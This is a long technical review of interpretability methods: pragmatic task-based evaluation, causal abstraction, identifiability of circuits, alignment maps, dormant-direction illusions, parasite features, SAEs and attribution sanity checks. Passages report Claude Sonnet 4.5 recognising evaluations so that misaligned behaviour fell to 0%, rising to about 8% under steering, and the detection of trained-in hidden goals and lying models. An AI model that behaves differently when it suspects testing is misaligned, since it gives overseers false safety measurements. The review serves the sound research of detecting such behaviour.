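A more radical response is to judge methods by whether they help achieve a practical goal, rather than by whether their explanations are faithful. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and his colleagues explain why their team gave up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They now choose a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, which they call a North Star. They then choose a proxy task, which is an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. They recommend trying simple methods first, such as prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing complicated ones only when those fail.

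Their first reason is that better tasks now exist. Recent models show behaviour that matters for safety, such as recognising when someone is testing them, and researchers can train a hidden goal into a model so they know the right answer in advance. Their second reason is disappointment with full reverse-engineering, which still looks far out of reach to them. SAEs leave an approximation error that shows no sign of disappearing, and when a researcher removes one component, others can compensate, which makes causal experiments harder to interpret.

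The third reason comes from the team's own mistakes. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. The error fell, but nobody could say what a lower error meant unless it reached zero. The team learned more by testing SAEs on tasks. It had predicted that probes built on SAE entries would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. SAEs also worked poorly for making models unlearn things. They did help researchers discover things they had not thought to look for, including a model's hidden goal. The team decided that SAEs were useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

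Nanda and his colleagues' main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%, so they learned that the 0% was misleading without having to understand the model in depth. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

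Judging methods by tasks can still take understanding into account. In one task, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to find it without being told what it was. A task can also be to test any prediction that could turn out false. For instance, if a single direction controls refusal, removing it should stop the model from refusing.

Google DeepMind's team calls reverse-engineering one bet among several, and wants researchers to judge it by the same kind of results as the others. Its argument depends partly on wanting research to be useful within about ten years. Someone willing to wait longer could reply that the uses of a scientific discovery are often impossible to predict. The team allows some research driven by curiosity, but it recommends setting a time limit on open exploration (it aims for two weeks) and then finding a task to check the results.

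### The causal reply

Joshi and colleagues object that success on one task doesn't show when a method will succeed on others. Suppose that in a benchmark for lie detectors, every lying model also writes down that it intends to lie. A detector that responds to the lie and one that responds to the written admission would both score 100%. If only one lie in ten comes with an admission in real use, the second detector would catch only 10% of lies. In their terms, the benchmark supports a general conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass it and then fail in real use. They cite model edits that revert when someone rephrases the prompt, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. They accept that success on tasks may be enough for exploration, but not for deployment where safety is at stake.

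The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Google DeepMind's team uses almost the same lie detector example to warn against optimising too hard for a proxy, and advises researchers to keep looking for ways a task could diverge from the goal. Both sides distrust reconstruction error and sparsity as measures of success. The refusal prediction involves an intervention, so it also counts as evidence on the second rung of the causal ladder. Causal theory already has practical uses too. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a post on a Stanford website, credits causal abstraction with improving the steering of language models.

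Joshi and colleagues also accept that what a researcher needs to know depends on the task. Classifying activations into two groups requires only that a method recover the concepts up to a linear mixture and a shift, because a flat boundary stays flat under both. Steering may require only finding the set of dimensions that a concept occupies, without separating those dimensions. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual element. Joshi and colleagues present these requirements as proposals to test. If tests support them, causal theory would explain why the right method depends on the question.

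The two sides mainly disagree about how to interpret the failure of SAE probes on unfamiliar data. Google DeepMind's team took it as a reason to work less on SAEs. Joshi and colleagues argue that the training data did not determine which entries should generalise, so researchers should improve how they constrain and evaluate SAEs. Both interpretations fit the result. Knowing why a method failed can help researchers repair it, but the repair may still take more effort than using a simpler method that already works.

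Repeated success on varied tasks is some evidence that a method will work on similar ones, even if nobody has proved which structure it relies on. Joshi and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that the pragmatic approach assumes what it tries to avoid. Their alternative has a similar gap, because a guarantee holds in deployment only if its assumptions do. They write that theory makes failures like that of the SAE probes predictable, but acknowledge that they have not yet tested such predictions in advance.

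The causal questions would help most in cases like the steering of Sonnet 4.5. Subtracting the vector might have revealed how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, or it might itself have caused some of the misaligned behaviour. The 8% figure alone fits both explanations, and Google DeepMind's team describes telling them apart as a core difficulty of this kind of work. One check would be to subtract unrelated vectors of the same length and see whether misaligned behaviour appears at a similar rate. A pragmatist has as much reason to run that check as a causal theorist, since the value of the result depends on it.

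## Whether the evidence singles out one explanation

A shared foundation helps a researcher choose between explanations only if it rules some of them out. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests of circuits and algorithms identify a single explanation in this sense. They trained networks small enough to check a very large share of the candidate explanations, and almost always found that several passed the tests.

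### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies. "Where-then-what" means finding a circuit that reproduces a behaviour and then interpreting its parts. "What-then-where" means starting with a candidate algorithm and searching the network for activations that match its variables.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. For where-then-what, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate consistent with its activations. For what-then-where, they took two algorithms, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", and searched for groups of neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

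| Question | Answers that passed |
| --- | --- |
| Which circuit computes XOR? | 85 circuits |
| Which gates does a given circuit use? | 536 interpretations on average |
| Which of the two algorithms does the network implement? | Both |
| Where are the algorithms' variables? | 159 mappings |

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates.

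### How much the explanations disagree

The explanations disagree less than the totals suggest. Some of the 85 circuits may contain others, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. Many interpretations also differ only in cases that never arise.

The paper's appendix shows this in a second XOR network, for a circuit with 24 interpretations. These interpretations use only six sets of thresholds for when each neuron counts as on, so there are only six accounts of which neurons are on for actual inputs. Each account has four versions, which differ only for combinations of neuron values that no input produces. For example, suppose one neuron is off only when both inputs are 1, and another is on only when both inputs are 0. The first is never off while the second is on, so a later neuron that copies the first behaves exactly like one that is on when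 either the first or the second is on.

An intervention can create the missing combination and tell such versions apart. The second network has 114,230 interpretations across all its circuits. When Méloux and colleagues used interchange interventions to test 56 algorithms on the same network, only four passed, with 12 mappings in total. All four are versions of "at least one, but not both", and two include a redundant step. The two searches count different things, so interventions may not explain the whole reduction, but the comparison still favours the causal view.

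Interventions don't always rule out all but one algorithm, though. The two algorithms that passed in the main example are really different. Méloux and colleagues measured accuracy by swapping one variable at a time. Swapping several together, as Geiger and colleagues did in their exhaustive check, might have ruled one out.

It is unclear how far these results apply to large models. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. Joining each of these to the complete first part of the network gives at least 3,209 circuits for the whole network. But they had made the last layers only three neurons wide to be able to search them, so this is still mostly a result about tiny networks.

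### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues matched the algorithms' variables to groups of neurons. Distributed alignment search allows more freedom, because it first translates the activations into new variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on this translation, which they call an alignment map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

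- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values from real inputs, which are the ones researchers make in practice.

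In the earlier example of adding three numbers, a network that computes b + c and then adds a fails the test for the algorithm that starts with S = a + b. A sufficiently flexible map can make it pass. Because each input produces a different activation, the map can recover a, b and c from the activation, compute a + b, and store it in one of its new variables. After a swap, the map converts the result back into an activation that makes the network output the sum the algorithm predicts. The researcher then credits the network with an addition that the map performed.

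The theorem establishes only that such a map exists, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested whether one could be found in practice. They trained maps on language models from the Pythia family, using sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% even for models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, yet they still pass the test for implementing an algorithm that does it. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored near 100% throughout training.

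Flexible maps did not always succeed. On a task about whether pairs of inputs match, accuracy for one of the three algorithms stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues think their flexible map was too small for that algorithm.

### What each restriction assumes

The obvious reply is to restrict the maps. Each restriction is an assumption about how the network stores information:

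| Permitted map | What it assumes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Select neurons | Each variable has its own neurons | Generally the lowest accuracy on the matching task |
| Rotate the activations | Variables lie along separate directions | Accuracy on the names task rose roughly as the 410-million-parameter model learned it |
| Use a reversible neural network | Variables may take any form that the map can recover | Near-perfect accuracy on the names task, even before training |

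The middle row seems to support the linear representation hypothesis, since the accuracy of rotations tracks how well the model can do the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that rotations sometimes score higher on the task than the model itself, so even a rotation may perform part of the task.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for restricting maps to linear ones. It reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do store information that way. But most searches have used linear maps and would have missed variables stored nonlinearly, which weakens this support.

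Another option is to allow flexible maps but test them on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy fell sharply, which suggests that it had partly memorised the training names. An ordinary held-out test is not always enough. On the matching task, a flexible map scored above 80% on held-out inputs even with an untrained network, compared with about 50% for guessing.

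A researcher can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the model and count only the gain in accuracy over that copy. By that standard, the most flexible map's near-perfect accuracy is not evidence of what the 410-million-parameter model learned, because the accuracy was just as high before training.

### The dispute over dormant directions

Restricting a search to single directions also leaves more than one possible explanation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction can change the output as expected even if the network doesn't normally use that direction.

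Their toy network copies its input x through three hidden units with the values

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x

The output is 2h₂ + h₃. The unit h₁ carries x, but the output doesn't use it. The unit h₂ could change the output, but it is always zero. So only h₃ copies x to the output.

Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from a run on x = 5. If the network stores x along the patched direction, the output should become 5.

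| Patched direction | Units after the patch | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row shows the illusion. The halfway direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along it because h₁ differs, and adding that amount in this direction raises both h₁ and h₂ by 2. Since h₁ is disconnected, the effect comes from h₂, the dormant unit. Makelov and colleagues report such directions in GPT-2 on the names task and on recalling facts. They expect to find them in most MLP layers between two communicating components, because many directions in an MLP's hidden activations don't affect the output of its last step.

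Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but dispute the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues' test removes the part of a direction that doesn't affect the next layer, then patches along what remains. If patching now has a much smaller effect, the direction is classed as illusory. Wu and colleagues applied the test to h₃, the correct answer. The output reached only 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ would be classed as illusory even though it does the copying.

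The same calculation gives 2.6 for the halfway direction, so the illusion scores higher than the correct answer. Rescaling the remaining part to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, raises the output to 5 for both directions, so neither looks illusory. Wu and colleagues are therefore wrong to say in a footnote that this rescaling would make h₃ look even worse. With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish the illusion from the correct answer in this network. It may do better in a real MLP, where the next layer reads many directions instead of one.

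Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The directions found in its MLP layers had an interchange intervention accuracy of at most 4.2%, while GPT-2 does the names task with 91.6% accuracy. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much the patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A patch can substantially reduce that preference without changing which name the model prefers, so these results show at most a partial effect.

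Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is about the purpose of the explanation. The halfway direction is good enough for someone who wants to control the output, but it is wrong as an account of how the network copies x. A better test, which sets whole units to zero, shows this. Setting both h₁ and h₂ to zero never changes the output, while setting h₃ to zero always makes the output zero. The test has to remove both h₁ and h₂ because removing only the halfway direction pushes h₂ below zero and brings the output to 0, which makes the direction look necessary. I therefore think Makelov and colleagues are right about the danger, even though their test for it fails on their own example.

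### Parasite features

One clue to the dormant unit is that h₂ is never active in a normal run. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version without that clue. A parasite feature links a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output, and the network may use both directions for other purposes.

In their example, a language model has one direction for the gender of a sentence's subject and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. No competent model chooses "is" or "are" by gender. Let g be the value along the gender direction, with −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Let s be the value along the verb direction, with the verb plural when s is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so s is −1 for both.

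We can convert the two numbers into u = g and w = s − g with a reversible linear map. For "the man", u is −1 and w is 0. If we replace u with its value for "the woman", 1, and convert back, s becomes w + u = 1. The model now writes "are", as if it had a rule that women take plural verbs.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a feature in Pythia-1B with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The map rotates the activations, then applies any reversible linear map to two of the resulting numbers. They proved that a linear map can link any two suitable directions if the groups of inputs lie far enough apart compared with the spread within each group, and proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

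Their other case was a serious hypothesis, unlike the rule about gender, which nobody would believe. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 into the tens column. The hypothesis, from a published benchmark, was that Llama-3.1-8B also computes this carry, but rotations had failed to find it. With the slightly more flexible map, they found a direction that changed the answer by 10 in the expected way.

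Several checks suggest that this was a parasite. Removing both dimensions lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The same signal could also change the answer by amounts other than 10, which a carry should not do. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved activations within the two dimensions, one direction separated the inputs and another, at right angles to it, changed the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, each input already lay in the region that produces its own output.

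The removal result is not quite conclusive. Accuracy dropped to 98.8%, compared with 99.12%, give or take 0.13 points, when random pairs of dimensions were removed. The drop was small but larger than that variation. Other components may also have compensated, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge. The model could still compute a carry elsewhere.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

SAEs have the same problem, though they start with no hypothesis to test, because the training objective alone determines the dictionary. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model and inserted dictionary entries from a larger one into a smaller one. As Lin and Liu report, about a third of the larger SAE's entries were missing from the smaller one. Leask and colleagues also trained an SAE on the entries of another SAE, and found that entries from larger dictionaries split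 into combinations of entries from smaller ones.

Dictionary size can change which features a dictionary finds. Suppose a network represents objects in three colours and three shapes, and each activation is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, all of length 1 and at right angles. A dictionary with six entries can hold the three colours and three shapes. Each object then uses two entries at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. A dictionary with nine entries can instead hold every combination, such as "blue square". Each object then uses one entry at strength √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41.

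Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the penalty favours combinations of colour and shape once the dictionary is large enough to include them. This happens even if every later layer reads colour and shape separately. The larger dictionary therefore does not simply show the network's own units in more detail.

Lin and Liu conclude that if no dictionary is the standard one, the decomposition is arbitrary up to a rotation. That is too strong for SAEs, because the penalty changes under rotation and rules out most alternatives. The missing third of the features could also be absent only because the smaller SAE had no room for them. The splitting is stronger evidence against treating entries as basic units. An intervention could help test whether the network uses colour and shape separately. If it does, subtracting "red" and adding "blue" should have the same effect on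 a circle as on a square.

### Reporting what the explanations share

One response is to accept that several equivalent explanations fit the evidence, and to claim only what they have in common. This can still be informative. In the XOR network with 12 mappings, every mapping assigns "both inputs are 1", or its opposite, to the same neuron in the first hidden layer. A researcher can report that with confidence while leaving open the question of which of two other neurons carries "at least one input is 1", on which the mappings disagree.

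Which explanations count as equivalent depends on the tests used to compare them. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities but make identical predictions. Two circuits in one network are usually not equivalent in that strong sense, because cutting a connection that only one of them uses could distinguish them.

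A network and an algorithm can also match exactly under interventions without anyone knowing which part of the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. This may not matter for predicting the output, but someone who wants to edit one variable needs to know where it is.

For large models, the main difficulty is that nobody can list every explanation that fits the evidence. Even if five searches find five circuits that share an attention head, a sixth circuit might work without it. Researchers can look for such a circuit by removing the head and repeating the search, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

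### Adding assumptions

Stronger assumptions can narrow the class of explanations that fit the evidence. Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the simplest explanation, but this did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected in favor of a completely different one just because it uses one more neuron.

Assumptions about the data can do more to single out one explanation. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. If its assumptions hold, the method recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. It can't separate concepts that always change together, such as sentiment and topic in the reviews of food and service. A researcher can check whether concepts change separately by looking at the texts, so this is a better kind of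 assumption than one about the network's hidden structure.

A network's nonlinearities may also help single out one explanation. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) studies two networks whose activations match up to a linear map and a shift. If this holds at adjacent layers, the task is hard enough, and the networks actually use their nonlinearities, then their individual neurons must also match, apart from order and scale. This is because a function like ReLU acts on each number separately, so rotating the activations changes its effect. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

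This fits Méloux and colleagues' finding that networks trained on more gates have fewer explanations, since training on more gates leaves a network with less spare capacity. But it shows only that two networks share the same units, which people may still be unable to interpret.

Another possibility is to limit how much a map can amplify its input. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that alignment maps are not unique, and it compares circuits through linear maps that can't amplify their input. A similar limit would rule out some parasite features, because many of them have to amplify a small difference between inputs to move the output far enough. It wouldn't rule out all of them, because rotations can produce parasites without amplifying anything.

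### Stability across runs

Researchers can also check for ambiguity by repeating a method's search on the same network to see whether it gives the same explanation each time. This takes little effort. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, searches from different starting points could return either h₃ or the halfway direction, because both score perfectly, so a researcher who ran only one search might never learn that there was another answer.

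Retraining the network tests a different claim, about what networks of a certain kind tend to learn. Two networks can compute XOR in different ways, so an explanation that fits only one of them may still be right about that one.

Stability does not show that an explanation is true in either case. An SAE with nine entries could return the same combinations of colour and shape every time because the penalty favours them. Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out that an alignment can be unique and still be parasitic, and a search could find the same false carry on every run. They had grounds to reject it only because they also removed the two dimensions and tried to change the answer by amounts other than 10.

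## Whether a theory of why a method works predicts its performance

A search can return the same wrong explanation every time, so stability can't confirm the theory behind a method. Performance might confirm it, but only if the test meets three conditions. The prediction has to be made before anyone knows the result. A rival theory has to predict a different result, because a result that both predict favours neither. And it has to be possible for the result to contradict the theory, which excludes anything that follows from algebra alone.

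*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two explanations have no such test. A model translates English into Spanish, and in its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine "el". The neuron could be responding to doctors or to men, and the training data fit both explanations, but a sentence about a male teacher would distinguish them.

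Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to meet three standards. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism on every run and on slightly different inputs. It is predictive if it states what should happen under specified conditions. They rate four families of methods:

| Family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
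| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAEs | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention maps | no | no | no |
| Probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

(A concept bottleneck model bases its output on concepts that experts have labelled, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray.) No family meets all three standards, but the ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Lee and colleagues argue for the SAE ratings in some detail, citing, for example, a refusal feature that an SAE found in chat data but that didn't carry over to ordinary web text. They don't discuss probes separately. Rating whole families is also odd, because the standards apply to claims, and researchers use the same method to support claims of very different strength.

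We can apply the same standards to theories about the methods themselves. The attribution experiments below date from 2018 to 2022 and are no longer current, but they remain useful because each was designed to connect a theory with a result.

### Counting principles

In 2020 Deng and colleagues counted how many of their three principles each of six attribution methods follows, and compared the counts with the methods' results on two benchmarks. The first was infidelity (lower is better), which they measured on three small digit-recognition networks by removing squares from the pictures. The second, measured on three larger image networks, used photographs in which people had drawn a box around the object. If the box contained n pixels, they took the n pixels with the highest attribution scores and calculated the fraction that fell inside the box.

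Infidelity fell and box accuracy rose as the number of principles increased. Deng and colleagues call the correlation strong, but they show it as trends in charts, without a coefficient. They had also drawn up the principles while analysing the same methods, so the results were unlikely to contradict the theory.

A simpler theory, that averaging gradients just removes noise from the scores, predicts much of the same order. Gradient×input uses a single gradient, Integrated Gradients averages many, and Expected Gradients averages even more, so under this theory the three methods should improve in that order whether or not the principles matter.

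The count of principles is also inconsistent. Deng and colleagues left LRP-ε out of the benchmarks because it is theoretically equivalent to gradient×input. Yet in their table, LRP-ε satisfies one principle and gradient×input satisfies none. Equivalent methods must perform equally well, so at least one of the two counts is wrong.

Their 2023 paper replaced the principle about baselines with complete allocation, which changes the predicted ranking. The table counts the principles that each list assigns to the six methods:

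| Method | 2020 list | 2023 list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient×input | 0 | 2 |
| Occlusion | part of 1 | 2 |
| Occlusion by patches | part of 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 3 |
| Expected Gradients | 3 | 3 |

The newer list no longer separates the top three methods, and it ranks occlusion by patches below gradient×input, which ranked last in 2020. If the 2020 trends are real, the improved theory fits them less well than the one it replaced.

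One comparison in the 2020 paper is a cleaner test because it changes only the order of the Taylor expansion being attributed. A second-order expansion approximates the network better than a first-order one, so it should reduce infidelity. Infidelity fell from 0.48 to 0.27 on one network, but only from 0.84 to 0.75 on another. This supports the principle of low approximation error, but not the practice of judging a method by how many principles it satisfies.

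### Life expectancy and credit

Han and colleagues theorize that attribution methods fit a simple function to the model near an input, and they tested this in three experiments using two datasets. The first dataset has 2,938 records of countries' health, economies and populations, with 20 input variables for predicting life expectancy. The second has 9,871 applications for home equity credit, with 24 variables for predicting whether the applicant avoided falling 90 days behind on payments. For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, and they explained predictions for 100 randomly chosen test cases.

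The first experiment compared scores from standard software with scores from the framework's formulas. They were very similar, which confirms the derivations but doesn't measure how well the methods perform. The second used a linear regression, and each method returned either the weights or the weights times the input. The algebra guarantees this, so a different result would have pointed to an error in the software or too few samples.

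Only the third experiment could have contradicted the theory. Han and colleagues took the k variables with the highest scores and either set them to zero or added random noise to them. If the explanation is good, this should change the output a lot. They did the same to the variables with the lowest scores, which should change the output very little. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient×input did best on the test with zeros, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best on the test with noise. This pattern held across datasets and models.

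Part of this result is circular. If k is 1 and the ranking ignores signs, occlusion selects the variable whose removal changes the output most, so no method can outperform it in a test that removes one variable. With a larger k, other methods can outperform occlusion because the variables can have joint effects that it misses.

Integrated Gradients and gradient×input make the test less circular. They scale all the variables together and never set a single one to zero, but they still did well when the test did. So it isn't quite true that each method won on exactly the changes it was built on. However, there is a plainer explanation for their success. Take the model 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 10):

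| | x₁ | x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient×input | 3 | 10 |
| Change in output when the variable is set to zero | 3 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of the output when noise of size 1 is added | 3 | 1 |

Gradient×input gives the right ranking for removal, and the gradient gives the right one for noise. The model is linear, so the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't limit how well one explanation can do everywhere, but which method does better still depends on the test. The third experiment can't show whether methods do well because they fit the right neighbourhood or just because some scores include the size of the input and others don't.

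Comparing SmoothGrad with the gradient would be a fairer test, because their scores have the same units. If the theory of neighbourhoods is right, SmoothGrad should generally do better when the test noise is as wide as its own, and the gradient should do better when the test noise is much narrower. If instead averaging always helps, SmoothGrad should do better in both cases.

Han and colleagues acknowledge the main problem, which is that the type of perturbation in the test directly determines how well a method performs. They advise choosing the perturbation as carefully as the method.

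### The clear pictures of guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation, introduced in 2014, seemed successful because its maps were so clear. Its map of a cat picture showed a recognisable cat, while the ordinary gradient produced scattered specks.

The gradient and deconvolution differ in how they pass values back through a ReLU unit. The gradient passes a value back only if the unit was active when the network ran. Deconvolution passes back only positive values, whether or not the unit was active. Guided backpropagation applies both conditions.

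A common explanation for maps of this type was that a network behaves roughly like a linear function, so the map displays its learned weights. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found a case where their own theory predicts something different. If the weights are random, the linear explanation predicts that the map should look like noise, whichever method produced it. Nie and colleagues proved that guided backpropagation instead returns approximately the input image if the network has enough filters (small sets of weights that it applies to each patch of the image). In the simplest network they studied, the gradient and deconvolution do return noise.

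We can see why in a network with eight ReLU units whose input is a patch of two pixels. The units' input weights are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Two units share each set of weights, and one adds its activation to the output while the other subtracts it. Each pair cancels, so the network outputs 0 for every patch. For the patch (1, 0), the active units are the ones with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1).

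| Method | What it adds up | Resulting map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Weights of active units, with a minus sign for those that subtract | (0, 0) |
| Deconvolution | Weights of all units that add to the output | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | Weights of active units that add to the output | (2, 0) |

Guided backpropagation returns the patch at twice its brightness, even though nothing in the patch affects the output. The active units have weights that point roughly the same way as the patch, and the method has discarded the units that would cancel them. With many random filters, the same happens for any patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, are needed to bring the error below 0.1.

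The analysis extends to deeper networks and to networks with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region. Max-pooling makes deconvolution copy the image too, though never perfectly, which might explain the odd textures in its maps.

The theory also accounts for how the methods behave on a trained network, VGG-16. When Nie and colleagues computed the maps for a different class, the gradient's map of a cat changed a great deal, while the maps from guided backpropagation and deconvolution stayed almost the same. Other researchers had already noticed this, so the theory explained a known result. Nie and colleagues also point out that the proof for random weights doesn't apply directly to trained ones.

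### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018), published the same year, tested the methods without relying on that proof. Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a map is useless for finding faults in a model if it doesn't depend on what the model has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer while the others stayed trained, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

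If Nie and colleagues are right, guided backpropagation should fail the first test, because it would produce something close to the image for both the trained and the random network. It did fail. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and a related method, Guided Grad-CAM, depended on neither the model's parameters nor its training data.

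That finding depends partly on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the comparison on images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked clearly different from those of a random network. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed, and the paper concludes that these checks give no reason to prefer one over the other.

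The two results are compatible if guided backpropagation copies the parts of an image to which the network's filters respond. Training on digits would then make the digit stand out. When one object fills most of an ordinary photograph, a copy of the image looks much like a map of the important pixels, so the original test can't easily distinguish the two. The claim by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation maps are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions therefore looks too strong for trained networks, though this doesn't affect their theorem about random networks.

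Researchers still use the check, and some read too much into passing it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the layers of a new image model, found that its maps changed a lot, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights. For the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a faulty method that gives x₁ the score w₂ and x₂ the score w₁ would also pass, because its scores change whenever the weights do.

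### AxBench and its reply

SAEs have no theorem like the one about guided backpropagation. The argument for steering with them is informal. If a dictionary entry matches a feature that the model uses, increasing its strength should produce the corresponding behaviour and change little else.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two versions of Google's Gemma 2, a family of small language models from 2024. They took 500 concepts for each task from lists of descriptions of SAE entries, and collected 144 labelled training examples for each concept. The model to be steered wrote half of the examples, which are the same for every concept. Another language model wrote the other half, which contain the concept. One set of tasks was to detect whether a text contains the concept. The test texts included difficult cases that used a related word in another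 sense.

The other set of tasks was to steer the model to include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three things: including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is pulled towards the lowest score. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, so an answer that mentions the concept in every sentence but ignores the instruction scores 0.

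Prompting was best at steering, followed by finetuning. Methods that learn a direction from the activations were best at detection. One of these takes the difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept. SAEs did worse than this simple method at both steering and detection.

The SAE's loss to prompting reveals little about how models store information, since developers train these models to follow instructions. Its loss to a difference of averages is more informative, because both methods steer along one direction and differ mainly in how they find it. The SAE's dictionary may lack good directions for these concepts, or it may contain them with the wrong descriptions. AxBench can't distinguish between these explanations, because the simpler method had labelled examples of each concept and the SAE had only an automatically written description of each entry.

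Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested the second explanation. They used posts from Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how often each SAE entry was active in each post, and looked for entries whose activity best predicted a tag. They then gave the entry that tag as its name and steered with it. Their comparison differed from AxBench in several ways:

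| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concepts | Automatic descriptions of SAE entries | Tags that people gave their posts |
| Entries tested | A sample of 500 per task | The 50 best matches between an entry and a tag, after filtering |
| Strength of steering | The same for every entry, by Jørgensen and Hansen's account | Chosen separately for each entry |
| SAEs | Less sparse | Very sparse, with about 10 entries active at a time |
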